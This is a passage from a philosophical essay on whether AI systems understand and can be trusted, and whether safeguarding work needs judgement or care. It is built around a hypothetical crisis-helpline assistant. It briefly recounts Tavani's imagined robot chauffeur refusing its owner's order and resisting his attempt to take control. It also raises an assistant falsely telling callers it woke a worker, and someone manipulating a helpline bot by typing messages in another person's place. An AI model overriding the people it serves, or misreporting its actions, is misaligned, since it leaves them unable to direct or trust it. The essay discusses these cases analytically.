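Relying on behaviour alone would also be a mistake. Block's lookup-table machine could pass any test of conversation, and the taxi network passed nearly every test until one included a closed street. Internal evidence can suggest where a system is likely to fail, and therefore which new situations to test. For instance, if researchers found that the assistant's decisions depended heavily on a state for "death", they could test it on messages that have nothing to do with death but should worry a counsellor.

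### What each position can accept

Thomists can accept all of these results. For Ross, no physical process is determinate, so nothing that researchers measure or change in a network could show that it really reasons. A better result than the one with the spider would make no difference, because he could say that the machine simulates the extra step too. The July findings make Leo XIV's remark about unknown internal representations a little less true, but they don't affect his main reasons for denying that AI systems understand, such as their lack of a body. Descartes is the exception within this tradition. He predicted what machines would fail to do, so a system that learns unfamiliar games counts against his view.

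The results don't refute Searle either. He argued that running a program doesn't make its states mean anything, and he never denied that a program could contain states that stand in for spiders. Gurnee and colleagues say their results have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to biology. In the collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues explain why evidence of a workspace might not settle whether an AI is conscious. Scientists developed workspace theory to explain how conscious states in people differ from unconscious ones, so it may leave out something that both have in common, such as living cells. But if "spider" is only an outsider's interpretation, Searle would now have to explain why the label let people predict the effect of an intervention they had never tried.

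Defenders of the grounding view can accept part of this evidence as support and set the rest aside. The experiments with France suggest that models have learned some of the relations between concepts that people's writing contains. This supports those who think a word gets its meaning from such relations. It won't persuade Bender and Koller, who can say that the link between "spider" and "8" only connects one piece of text to another. Someone who thinks a state's content depends on what training selected it for would also need to study how the state developed, which the finished model can't show. A defender of grounding who wants a connection to perception could be persuaded by evidence that a model identifies a hamster in a photograph and then reasons about it with the same states it uses for the word "hamster".

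These results matter most to functionalists, who hold that understanding consists in having the right internal organisation. If they are right, the swaps are direct evidence of understanding, while the kiwis, the missing rhymes and the nonexistent streets are evidence against it. They can't use the successes to show that a model understands and then dismiss the failures as irrelevant. So a functionalist who thinks the assistant understands the hamster message should be able to say what would change her mind. She might change it, for example, if suppressing whatever states represent the girl's attachment to her hamster made no difference to whether the assistant rang the phone.

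## Whether a system without a human mind can be trusted

The helpline has to decide who answers messages at two in the morning, even though philosophers don't yet agree about understanding. Suppose the manager installs the assistant and says she trusts it. She may only mean that it has worked so far and that she expects it to keep working. Several philosophers think she shouldn't call this trust, because trust is an attitude towards someone who can care about us or be accountable to us. Others think we can trust things that have no mind. The dispute is partly about the word "trust" and partly about what the manager and the girl can expect, and from whom.

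### Betrayal and disappointment

Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Annette Baier used this example in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) to separate reliance from trust. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were counting only on his habits. Baier thought that when you trust someone, you count on her goodwill towards you, which is why she can betray you.

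You can also keep relying on people after you stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, you may still have to buy food there. You might no longer trust the other customers, but still rely on their fear of the new security guards to stop them from tampering with the food.

Baier thinks that trusting someone means, roughly, accepting that she could harm you while not expecting her to. We accept this risk because we need help looking after the things we value, and anyone who can look after something can usually also damage it. Helpers need some freedom to decide how to do the job, and they can misuse it even when they mean well. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. The helpline gives its assistant some of this freedom by letting it decide which messages are worth waking someone for.

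Betrayal is a rougher test of trust than it first appears. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down", and that most later philosophers have ignored the second half. A friend who forgets to meet you at the station has let you down, but it would be melodramatic to say she betrayed you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses parents who lend their teenager the car even though they think he may well abuse their trust, hoping that this will eventually make him more responsible. If he brings it back with a dent, they may be disappointed, but they can hardly claim he betrayed them.

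### What we expect from people we trust

Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it needs.

On a few accounts, you trust someone if you judge that the risk of relying on her is low, whatever her reasons for doing what you want. Trust then requires only good prediction, so you can trust a lift in the same way as a friend. Critics object that this describes reliance rather than trust.

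Philosophers sometimes group Russell Hardin with this account, but he set a stricter condition. He thought a trustworthy person treats your interests as part of her own because she wants to keep up her relationship with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He wants to keep the relationship and his behaviour is predictable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The company that sells the assistant might be in a similar position. It wants to keep the helpline as a customer, so it has a reason to care about the teenagers' safety, but perhaps only as far as the helpline can check.

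Building on Baier's idea of goodwill, Karen Jones argued in 1996 that trusting someone means being optimistic about her goodwill and competence, and expecting her to be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. But a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her, and you can trust a stranger to give you honest directions without supposing that she feels warmly towards you. Jones later dropped the appeal to goodwill. If the word covers only friendly feeling, it leaves out too many people we trust, and if it also covers traits such as conscientiousness, it means little more than having some decent motive. In her later view, a trustworthy person treats your counting on her as a reason to do what you need.

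Katherine Hawley thought motives don't matter to whether someone is trustworthy. On her account, you trust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to do it and will do it. Suppose your colleague John always brings too many sandwiches to work. You can rely on him for lunch, but he has never committed himself to feeding you, so you can't complain if he stops. A nurse does have a commitment to give you the right dose, and Hawley would count her as trustworthy in this respect even if she is careful only because she is afraid of losing her job.

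Margaret Urban Walker argues that when we trust people, we expect them to do what they should and hold them responsible if they don't. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley's commitment account. A sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. So commitment doesn't fully explain trust either, though it explains most everyday cases better than goodwill does.

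### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI fails every account on which trust is more than reliance. He limits this to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If trust requires goodwill, whoever we trust must be able to care about us and be moved by our trust. AI has no emotions, so it can't.
2. If trust requires responsibility, whoever we trust must be an appropriate target of blame. AI can't be morally responsible for what it does, so it isn't.
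3. If trust requires only good prediction, AI can meet the requirement, but this is just reliance.
4. Therefore, we can rely on AI but can't trust it.

Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betraying him, because its program left it no freedom to do anything else.

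The premise about emotions is plausible for current systems if goodwill requires feeling, since few specialists think these systems feel anything. But Jones came to think that trust doesn't require goodwill. Some philosophers also argue that language models have goals in an undemanding sense, and a stable goal of keeping a caller safe would serve some of the purposes we want goodwill to serve.

Hawley's account requires the trusted party to have a commitment, but not to be open to blame, so it doesn't exclude language models just because nobody can shame or punish them in any ordinary way. To rule AI out on her account, Ryan would need to show that it can't have commitments, which depends on whether a commitment can come from a system's designers or the role they gave it. He can reply that a commitment isn't worth much if nobody can hold you to it, and that if we can hold only the designers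 to it, the commitment is really theirs.

Ryan also worries about the consequences of talking as if we could trust AI. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission wrote that both AI technology and the people and organisations behind it should be trustworthy. Ryan thinks describing the technology this way could help companies avoid responsibility. Andreas Matthias had argued that it might be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan finds it absurd that a carmaker could shrug its "metaphorical shoulders" after a crash because its car had made the decision.

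He is right about the carmaker, but that is only a weak reason to avoid the word "trust". A farmer can say he trusts his dog with the sheep and still pay for the lamb it kills. The word matters less than whether somebody has agreed to answer for the system's failures, and a helpline can arrange this whatever its manager says about the assistant.

### What trust is for

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, starts from what trust does for us. Many of our plans depend on other people, who could ruin them. But people, unlike the weather, can respond to our dependence on them. If you tell a friend a secret and she knows you are counting on her, she has an extra reason to keep it. Trust therefore helps reduce the risk it involves.

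Trusting a machine serves no purpose if the machine can't respond to trust. In a post on the same argument, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that trusting YouTube won't make it recommend better videos, and that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turning won't change how it plans your next journey. He thinks we should direct our trust and blame at the developers of these systems, who can respond to both.

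This improves on Ryan's argument because it doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. But YouTube and Google Maps are examples that favor the argument. If the girl types "please, you're the only person I've told", the model's reply will probably change, so trusting a machine may affect what it does.

Al could say that the model is responding to a caller's words, not to her trust, just as it would to a request for a pancake recipe. The helpline could investigate this by comparing conversations in which a caller says she is depending on the assistant with similar ones in which she doesn't. If the assistant is more careful about asking questions and ringing the phone when she says this, it is doing at least part of what Al wants from a trustworthy friend. If only its tone gets warmer, her trust has made things worse, because she feels safer but her risk is the same.

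Blame is harder to apply to an AI model. A friend blamed for letting a secret slip can carry the lesson into all her other friendships. An angry message to a model may change the rest of that conversation, but the model's weights stay fixed, so the message makes no difference to the next caller unless the developers act on it.

### Dogs, hospitals and ropes

People say they trust their dogs, their banks and the courts, none of which is a human being. Anyone who argues that we can trust only humans would have to explain why these are not counterexamples.

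Al thinks that a trustworthy dog responds to its owner's trust, and that a hospital can be trustworthy because its staff can respond to their patients' trust. If the staff were indifferent to that trust, he wouldn't call the hospital trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. Many patients would be delighted with such a hospital, though they might reasonably worry about what its staff would do once perfect care became expensive.

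Ryan, by contrast, puts dogs in the same category as lifts and computers. He thinks a dog that tears up the couch while you are at work has disappointed you but hasn't betrayed you. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that we talk of trusting pets and cars only because we treat them as slightly human, and that nobody would talk of trusting a wild animal. These three critics of trust in AI disagree about dogs, which suggests that the ordinary use of the word "trust" won't settle whether machines can be trusted.

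Giubilini draws a clearer contrast with an example from Richard Holton. You are climbing a rock and can either grab a rope or take a friend's hand. Even if you think they are equally likely to hold, the choices are different, because your friend can decide whether to make the effort. You could work out whether the rope will take your weight, and perhaps whether your friend is strong enough, but Giubilini thinks you can't calculate whether she will be willing.

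The helpline assistant isn't much like a rope or a friend. Nobody expects it to stop trying because it is bored or dislikes the girl, but its behaviour is much harder to predict than a rope's. It might work for a thousand callers and then fail because one of them phrased her message unusually. This is a reason to test it more thoroughly than a rope, but it doesn't make the assistant a friend.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks dogs are a useful model for high-risk AI, mainly in war and medicine. He suggests thinking of the people who use such systems as handlers. A handler knows her dog's strengths and limits, and it is clear who is responsible for the dog. Wood admits that the comparison fails in places. One way it fails for the helpline is that a handler can watch one dog closely, but the night worker can't watch every conversation at once.

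### A different kind of trust for machines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He thought only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If he is right, calling a program untrustworthy is also a mistake.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply that trust in machines and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. In both, we rely on a person or machine when we could get hurt, and we want more than reliability. We might want goodwill or a sense of obligation from a person, while from an AI system they think we want fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for our autonomy.

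One example is software for detecting skin cancer. Some programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some work much worse on dark skin. Usually no one can reconstruct how a program reached a diagnosis, so a doctor can't easily tell when it is wrong.

The example supports their demands better than it supports their use of the word "trust". A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and we can say so without appealing to a new kind of trust. Transparency and oversight go beyond reliability, because they determine how we would find out about a failure and who could correct it. But a manager could insist on both and still say that she relies on the program rather than trusts it.

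People and AI systems also offer different kinds of assurance. Zanotti and colleagues imagine climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie could get distracted but has a moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose, which gives you some assurance. They argue that the equivalent for AI comes from the values and constraints its developers built into it. But those constraints only make some of the assistant's outputs less likely. The obligation to you lies with the developers and the helpline.

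### Doing what it is for

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to give a single account of trustworthiness for people and machines. They say that being trustworthy in some respect means being strongly disposed to meet your obligations in that respect. Machines don't have obligations in the usual sense, but Simion and Kelp argue that anything with a function is subject to norms. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that beats too slowly is working badly. Similarly, an AI system for diagnosing cancer ought to find tumours, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so.

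They think Hawley's appeal to commitments works less well for machines. Even if a system's design commits it to certain things, the design may be bad. A diagnostic system whose designers forgot to include common tumours would do everything its design requires, yet nobody should trust it as much as one that finds them. They add that a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere would break no commitments but would be useless.

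Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, objects that Simion and Kelp's account doesn't extend to every kind of AI. One of his examples is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly by spreading conspiracy theories, in which case it would seem to be perfectly trustworthy on their account. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that it is trustworthy only when it comes to keeping people watching.

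That reply makes the account consistent, but it also makes "trustworthy" much less reassuring. Suppose a company developed the helpline's assistant to keep people chatting. The assistant might be highly trustworthy at this even if the girl was still chatting happily when she should have been talking to the worker next door. So the helpline has to ask what the system is for and whether it fits the girl's needs, as well as how well the system does it.

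Kelp and Simion also respond to the objection that machines can't betray us. They suggest that disappointment goes with expectations that are predictions, such as that John will bring sandwiches, and betrayal with expectations that are demands, such as that a nurse give you the right dose. There are things an AI system should do, so we can have the second kind of expectation about it, and perhaps it can betray us. But a heart should pump blood too, and we don't feel betrayed when it fails. These expectations only justify saying that something has gone wrong, while betrayal seems to need someone who wronged you.

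They have a better argument against using betrayal as the test of trust. "In God we trust" is the official motto of the United States, and many believers think that God is perfectly good and so couldn't betray anyone. If these believers really trust God, then trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal.

Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* defends the requirement of goodwill. She proposes that we trust the whole network around an AI system, as long as the people in it have goodwill and the machines in it are reliable. This fits the helpline, where the girl's safety depends on the worker, the manager, the developers and the model. Kelp and Simion object that a network can be unjust even when everyone in it means well. The assistant might pass all its tests and still miss warning signs from teenagers whose slang was rare in the training text, although nobody at the helpline or the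 company wished them harm. Goodwill would help only if it led someone to look for such failures.

### Treating reliance as the main question

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that this debate will ever end and proposes starting from reliance instead. We want our reliance on an AI system to be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can really do. When the system helps with decisions, whether reliance is appropriate depends on how well people and the system perform together. Trust is then a measure of how efficient the reliance is. Other things being equal, the less you need to monitor a system that you appropriately rely on, the more you trust it.

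Suppose the helpline gets 200 messages between midnight and seven, and a worker needs three minutes to check each of the assistant's decisions. Checking them all would take ten hours, which is more than one person can do in a seven-hour shift, so the manager needs to know which decisions to leave unchecked. She might have someone review every conversation that mentions self-harm and a random tenth of the rest, and cut back only if the reviews keep finding no mistakes.

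Ferrario's proposal helps the girl less. She isn't monitoring anything and has no records to consult, and she may be about to tell the assistant something she has never told anyone. It matters a great deal to her whether anyone involved would care if things went wrong. Ferrario accepts that some philosophers will always want trust to include things like care, and he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

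### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman have studied how people use words connected with trust. Wood reports that they found four groups of words, which describe someone as reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. The first two qualities belong to what they call performance trust, and the last two belong to moral trust. We usually want both kinds from people, but tend to care more about performance with machines.

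Given this distinction, much of the argument between Ryan and his critics is about which word to use, and the manager would learn nothing new about her assistant by settling it. They all agree that an AI system can be capable and reliable, which Ryan calls reliance and Simion and Kelp call trustworthiness, or at least the part of it that concerns doing one's job. Hardly any of them thinks that current systems wish us well.

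They disagree in substance about moral trust. Wood imagines two targeting systems. One always finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them, but takes no account of civilians nearby. The other strikes less consistently, because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. On performance alone, the first may look better. Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank them on a single scale of trustworthiness, since they are good at different things and which one we should want depends on the mission.

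Both systems are machines, so we can apparently ask some of the questions behind moral trust without assuming that a machine has a conscience. The same goes for questions about sincerity. A helpline can check whether the assistant tells callers it has woken someone when it hasn't, and whether it tells frightened teenagers what they want to hear. An assistant that passes these checks behaves honestly, whatever, if anything, is going on inside it.

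Ryan and Al could accept all this and still say that it leaves out what moral trust gives us beyond the checks. When a good volunteer faces a situation nobody planned for, we expect her to ask what the girl needs, because she cares about the answer. We have no such reason to expect good behaviour from the assistant outside the range of cases it was designed and tested for. This difference would affect how safe the girl is, not only what we should call her attitude. But the objection is partly a prediction about behaviour, so new and difficult cases could count for or against it.

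### How people decide whether to trust a machine

Psychologists have found that people care whether a machine has a mind. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine experiments in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Their participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tried to make the machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice, or by making them seem more expert or more able to feel. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to get rid of.

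These experiments were done before millions of people talked to chatbots every day. They also measured what people thought acceptable, which may differ from what people do when they need help. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming studied behaviour in *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 410 people how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing a language model's advice.

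People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice much more readily. But those who thought it was more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and those who attributed more feelings and other experiences to it tended to follow it less. This makes sense if taking advice mostly requires performance trust, since people can believe an adviser knows the answer without believing it can feel pain. The results are correlations, so they don't show that making a model seem less emotional would make people listen to it. They also don't show whom a teenager would confide in.

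Two other studies from 2025 come closer to this. Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht had 556 people compare replies to descriptions of emotional experiences. The participants rated replies written by AI as more compassionate than those written by people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies about their own emotional situations, some labelled as human and others as AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, especially when the replies emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

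These findings are compatible, since people may prefer the AI's wording and still value the same words more when they believe someone meant them. If so, the participants partly agree with Baier and Jones in wanting support to come from somebody who cares, though they can't tell from the text whether it does.

### Systems that only seem human

People readily see minds in things. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and a circle and described chases, fights and escapes. A chatbot gives people far more cues that suggest a mind. It talks about itself and remembers what they said a moment ago, and its developers may have given it a name and a voice. People may respond to it as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer.

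If people dislike machines making moral decisions partly because machines don't seem to feel, a developer who wants people to accept a machine in a sensitive job might overcome their dislike by making the machine seem to feel. People would then regard the machine differently, even though it would be no better at noticing danger.

Trusting AI too little also does harm. Kelp and Simion point out that some AI systems are better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people who distrust these systems may refuse to rely on them. A teenager who writes to nobody because she thinks a machine can't help is no safer than one who trusts the machine too much. So the helpline should try to give callers an accurate idea of what its assistant can do, rather than make it seem as cold and mechanical as possible.

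Baier suggested that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. Suppose the girl keeps writing because she believes someone is sitting up and worrying about her. Her trust probably wouldn't survive finding out that the worker is asleep and a program is writing the replies. If she finds out in the middle of the night, she may stop writing when she most needs help.

The helpline could avoid this by telling her at the start that she is writing to a program, that a person is asleep in the next room, and that the program can wake that person. It could also explain what sort of message will make the program do this, and that the program sometimes gets it wrong. She would then be relying on the program to notice that she is in danger, and trusting the people who put it there. Some teenagers might write less after reading this, while others might find it easier to tell a machine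 something embarrassing. The helpline would have to find out which effect is larger among its own callers.

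## Whether protecting people requires judgement, conscience or care

Telling the girl that she is writing to a program doesn't settle whether a program should be reading her message. Some people would object even if the assistant had an excellent record, because they think looking after someone takes judgement, a conscience or the ability to care. Whether they are right depends partly on what the work involves.

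### What a safeguarding task demands

A safeguarding task is work whose purpose is to protect people from serious harm. Lifeguards, school nurses and people who answer helplines all do such work.

Protecting people requires noticing danger. Where danger has a consistent sign, reliable performance is enough, which is why a smoke alarm can do it. Some of a helpline's work is similar. If someone writes "I've taken forty tablets", the assistant should ring the phone, and a list of phrases might be enough to trigger that call.

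Helpers also have to interpret situations they haven't met before. Suppose a boy writes that his uncle has started paying for his phone and gets angry whenever he leaves it at home. This may not be on anyone's list of warning signs, but someone who knows what phones can do, and why one person might want to control another, will wonder if the uncle is tracking him. The helper needs that understanding, but it is less obvious that she needs human nature, which won't help a volunteer who has never heard of location sharing see the risk.

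Protecting someone also means putting her safety first when it conflicts with something else. The girl may beg the assistant not to tell anyone, and the worker may have complained about last night's false alarms. People usually put her safety first because they want her to be safe. A lift door that reopens when it touches an arm also puts safety ahead of the timetable without wanting anything, but its designers had only that one conflict to resolve and did so in advance. In conflicts that nobody foresaw, a helper needs good aims, or at least a stable tendency to choose whatever keeps the girl safe.

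Some callers will try to manipulate the helper. A father looking for his son might pose as a worried aunt and ask where the boy is staying. Experience of other people helps a volunteer recognise this, but people also give in to threats, flattery and old friendships. A time lock on a bank vault resists robbers better than a cashier does, because nobody can talk it into opening early. The helpline can get similar protection by giving its assistant no access to addresses. It can't prevent every trick this way, since an assistant that ignored what callers wrote would be useless. If the girl's boyfriend takes her phone and types "lol ignore that, I was joking", the assistant needs to understand the conversation so far to suspect that someone else is typing.

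Finally, someone has to answer for failures. If the girl dies, her parents will want to know what happened and who decided to leave her with a program. They may want an apology, compensation or a trial. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for military robots that can respond appropriately to blame, since any robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes get it wrong. A robot that learned from blame would be better than one that didn't, but the parents would still want to hear from somebody who could have chosen differently. Only a person, or an organisation made up of people, seems able to meet that demand. They needn't be the one who read the message, just as a hospital can answer for a faulty heart monitor.

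### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, thought people should not give some work to computers even if computers could do it. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview, largely by turning patients' statements into questions. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum regarded ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem. He argued that a general solution was impossible because the meaning of everyday conversation depends so much on context. But many people took ELIZA for the general solution, and some psychiatrists suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

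In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". These tasks included the work of judges and psychiatrists. He granted that a computer might sometimes decide correctly in such work, but thought it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Joseph Weizenbaum's book, describes his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. According to the summary, he thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. His own sentence is more cautious because it includes the word "now", which leaves open what we should do if somebody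 finds a way to make a computer wise.

Weizenbaum also worried about what happens to people who think only in terms of calculation. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a lecture slide on his book, gives an example from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but didn't feel a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

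The helpline's manager could make a similar mistake if she asked only which system catches more emergencies, and not whether a teenager in despair should have somebody to talk to. But the scientists in the story were human, so they had whatever capacity for wisdom people have. The story shows that people can fail to use their judgement, which is a different problem from machines not having any.

Weizenbaum's rule also requires a way to tell which tasks demand wisdom. Recognising that forty tablets are an emergency doesn't demand it. The manager probably needs wisdom to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more emergency, but she has to make that decision whether she employs a person or a program.

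### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He meant this partly to explain why computers couldn't understand ordinary stories. He thought that a reader has to be able to care about things like guilt or self-respect to follow a story about them, and that only a being that cares about who it is can do that.

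Haugeland's claim has done badly as a prediction about what computers would get wrong. A current language model can usually explain why a character in a story feels ashamed, though few people think it has ever felt ashamed itself. His claim may still be true of what it takes to read as a person does. The question for the helpline is then whether a reader that doesn't care makes different mistakes from one that does.

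Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who died in 2025, developed the idea further in *Reckoning and Judgment*, which divides intelligence into two kinds. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. By "dispassionate", he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

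A reckoning system manipulates representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement requires a system to direct itself towards the world, to tell things apart from its representations of them, and to distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible and what is impossible. It also has to care about these differences. Suppose a volunteer writes "low risk" in the log and then reads that the girl won't be needing her bike either. The volunteer changes the entry because her concern is for the girl, not for the log itself. On Smith's view, the assistant might change its entry too, but it wouldn't care whether the entry was true.

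Smith was frightened that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less judgement from one another. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of his, agrees with both fears in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had even begun to address what building judgement would involve, and Mitchell thinks this is still true.

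Mitchell illustrates the difficulty with a Sesame Street story that Deb Raji and her colleagues used in a paper about AI tests. Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Mitchell says that AI can't yet reliably deal with what is behind that door, however much data it is trained on. People cope because they are involved in the world and can work out what to do in new situations.

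If only systems that care can handle messages unlike any they have seen, the assistant will keep failing on such messages, however many familiar ones it gets right.

### Whether the ideal tells us when to use AI

Smith concluded from his account that, until AI is genuinely intelligent, people should use it only if they are ready to take responsibility for every inference it makes, every piece of data it uses and every way it divides up the world. Taken literally, this rule excludes nearly every use of a language model, because nobody can check what each of its billions of weights contributes to a reply.

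Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, accepts that Smith's ideal may be a good standard for intelligence but doubts that it tells us when to use AI. People often fail to meet it, as Smith admitted. Even if a person is capable of judgement, we still need to know how often and how well she uses it, and what happens when she doesn't. Pamuk thinks the choice between a person and a machine should depend on how likely each is to make a mistake and how bad the mistakes would be. In her view, we may not need a machine to be committed to our survival if its calculations are good enough at ensuring it.

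She also points out that Smith never defends his ideal against rivals. Thomas Hobbes said reason was "nothing but reckoning". Utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that produces the most good overall, wouldn't accept a sharp line between problems of calculation and problems of judgement. People's idea of intelligence also changes. In the eighteenth century, they saw feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but once machines could do the sums, they started to call such work mindless.

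Pamuk finds a possible way to draw Smith's line between judgement and reckoning in the work of another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, who connects judgement with politics and with seeing things from other people's point of view. Perhaps political decisions need judgement, while purely technical ones need only reckoning. If so, it takes judgement to decide how much of a teenager's privacy the helpline may give up to keep her safe, because people with different interests and values have a stake in the answer. Reading a message may take judgement too, though it might seem more technical. If a boy writes that his father "only hits me when I deserve it", the assistant needs some view of what parents may do to their children, and people disagree about that.

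Coeckelbergh also worries that people just follow AI recommendations because the statistics behind them seem so authoritative. After a month in which every "low risk" label was right, the night worker may stop reading the conversations behind the labels, and the helpline would then still have a person involved but not her judgement.

Pamuk is right that Smith's ideal alone can't settle whether to install the assistant. But if caring about the girl helps a volunteer handle situations nobody planned for, caring is still relevant to Pamuk's comparison because it may lead to fewer mistakes.

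### Acting for the right reasons

Other arguments don't depend on mistakes. In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

They first argue that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a computer to apply. John Stuart Mill wrote that "rules of conduct cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions", and someone has to recognise the exceptions. This argument is strong against a machine that applies a list of moral rules, but weaker against a language model, which has learned from an enormous number of examples of people making exceptions and arguing about them.

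Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always made the same decisions as a good soldier:

1. There is a strong moral reason not to leave decisions about killing to something that can't act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, you need an attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of what you are doing.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a strong moral reason not to use them for these decisions.

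They support it with two imaginary soldiers. One hates the ethnic group that most of the enemy belong to and joins a just war because it lets him kill them, though he never breaks the laws of war. The other is a sociopath who also follows those laws but does not treat anyone's suffering as a reason to do or avoid anything. They think that it would be wrong for a state to adopt a policy of sending such men to fight, and that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

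A functionalist might reject the premise that these machines have no attitudes. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the argument is unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) accepts that machines can't act for the right reasons but points out that they can't act for the wrong ones either. Ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but this isn't guaranteed. The paper concludes that if reasons are all that matter, a machine that can't have bad reasons is preferable to all but ideal soldiers.

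This seems right about the soldier who hates his enemies, since a machine wouldn't enjoy killing them. It is less convincing about the sociopath. We worry about him partly because we suspect he will do something terrible when the rules don't cover a situation, and the same worry applies to a machine.

Purves and his co-authors think their objection to autonomous weapons could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so they don't want an absolute ban. They consider a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary landmine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without having the right reasons, but it also wouldn't kill children who step on it. They accept that we have to weigh the objection against the lives saved.

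Their argument is even weaker for rescue than for killing. If a sociopathic lifeguard saves you from drowning for his wages, you may not admire him, but you would still want him to save you. Killing is different because the victim or their family can demand a justification, and it matters whether the killer was acting on one. The helpline mostly helps people, but it sometimes imposes things on them. If the assistant's alarm leads the worker to send police to the girl's home against her wishes, she can reasonably ask who made that decision and why.

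### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without any experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms can't be moral agents for the same reason. She holds that you have to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

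The claim about pain needs qualification, because a few people are born unable to feel physical pain and can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. They do experience other kinds of suffering, such as grief, so Véliz could say that some experience of suffering is enough. That requirement would still exclude the assistant, assuming it feels nothing.

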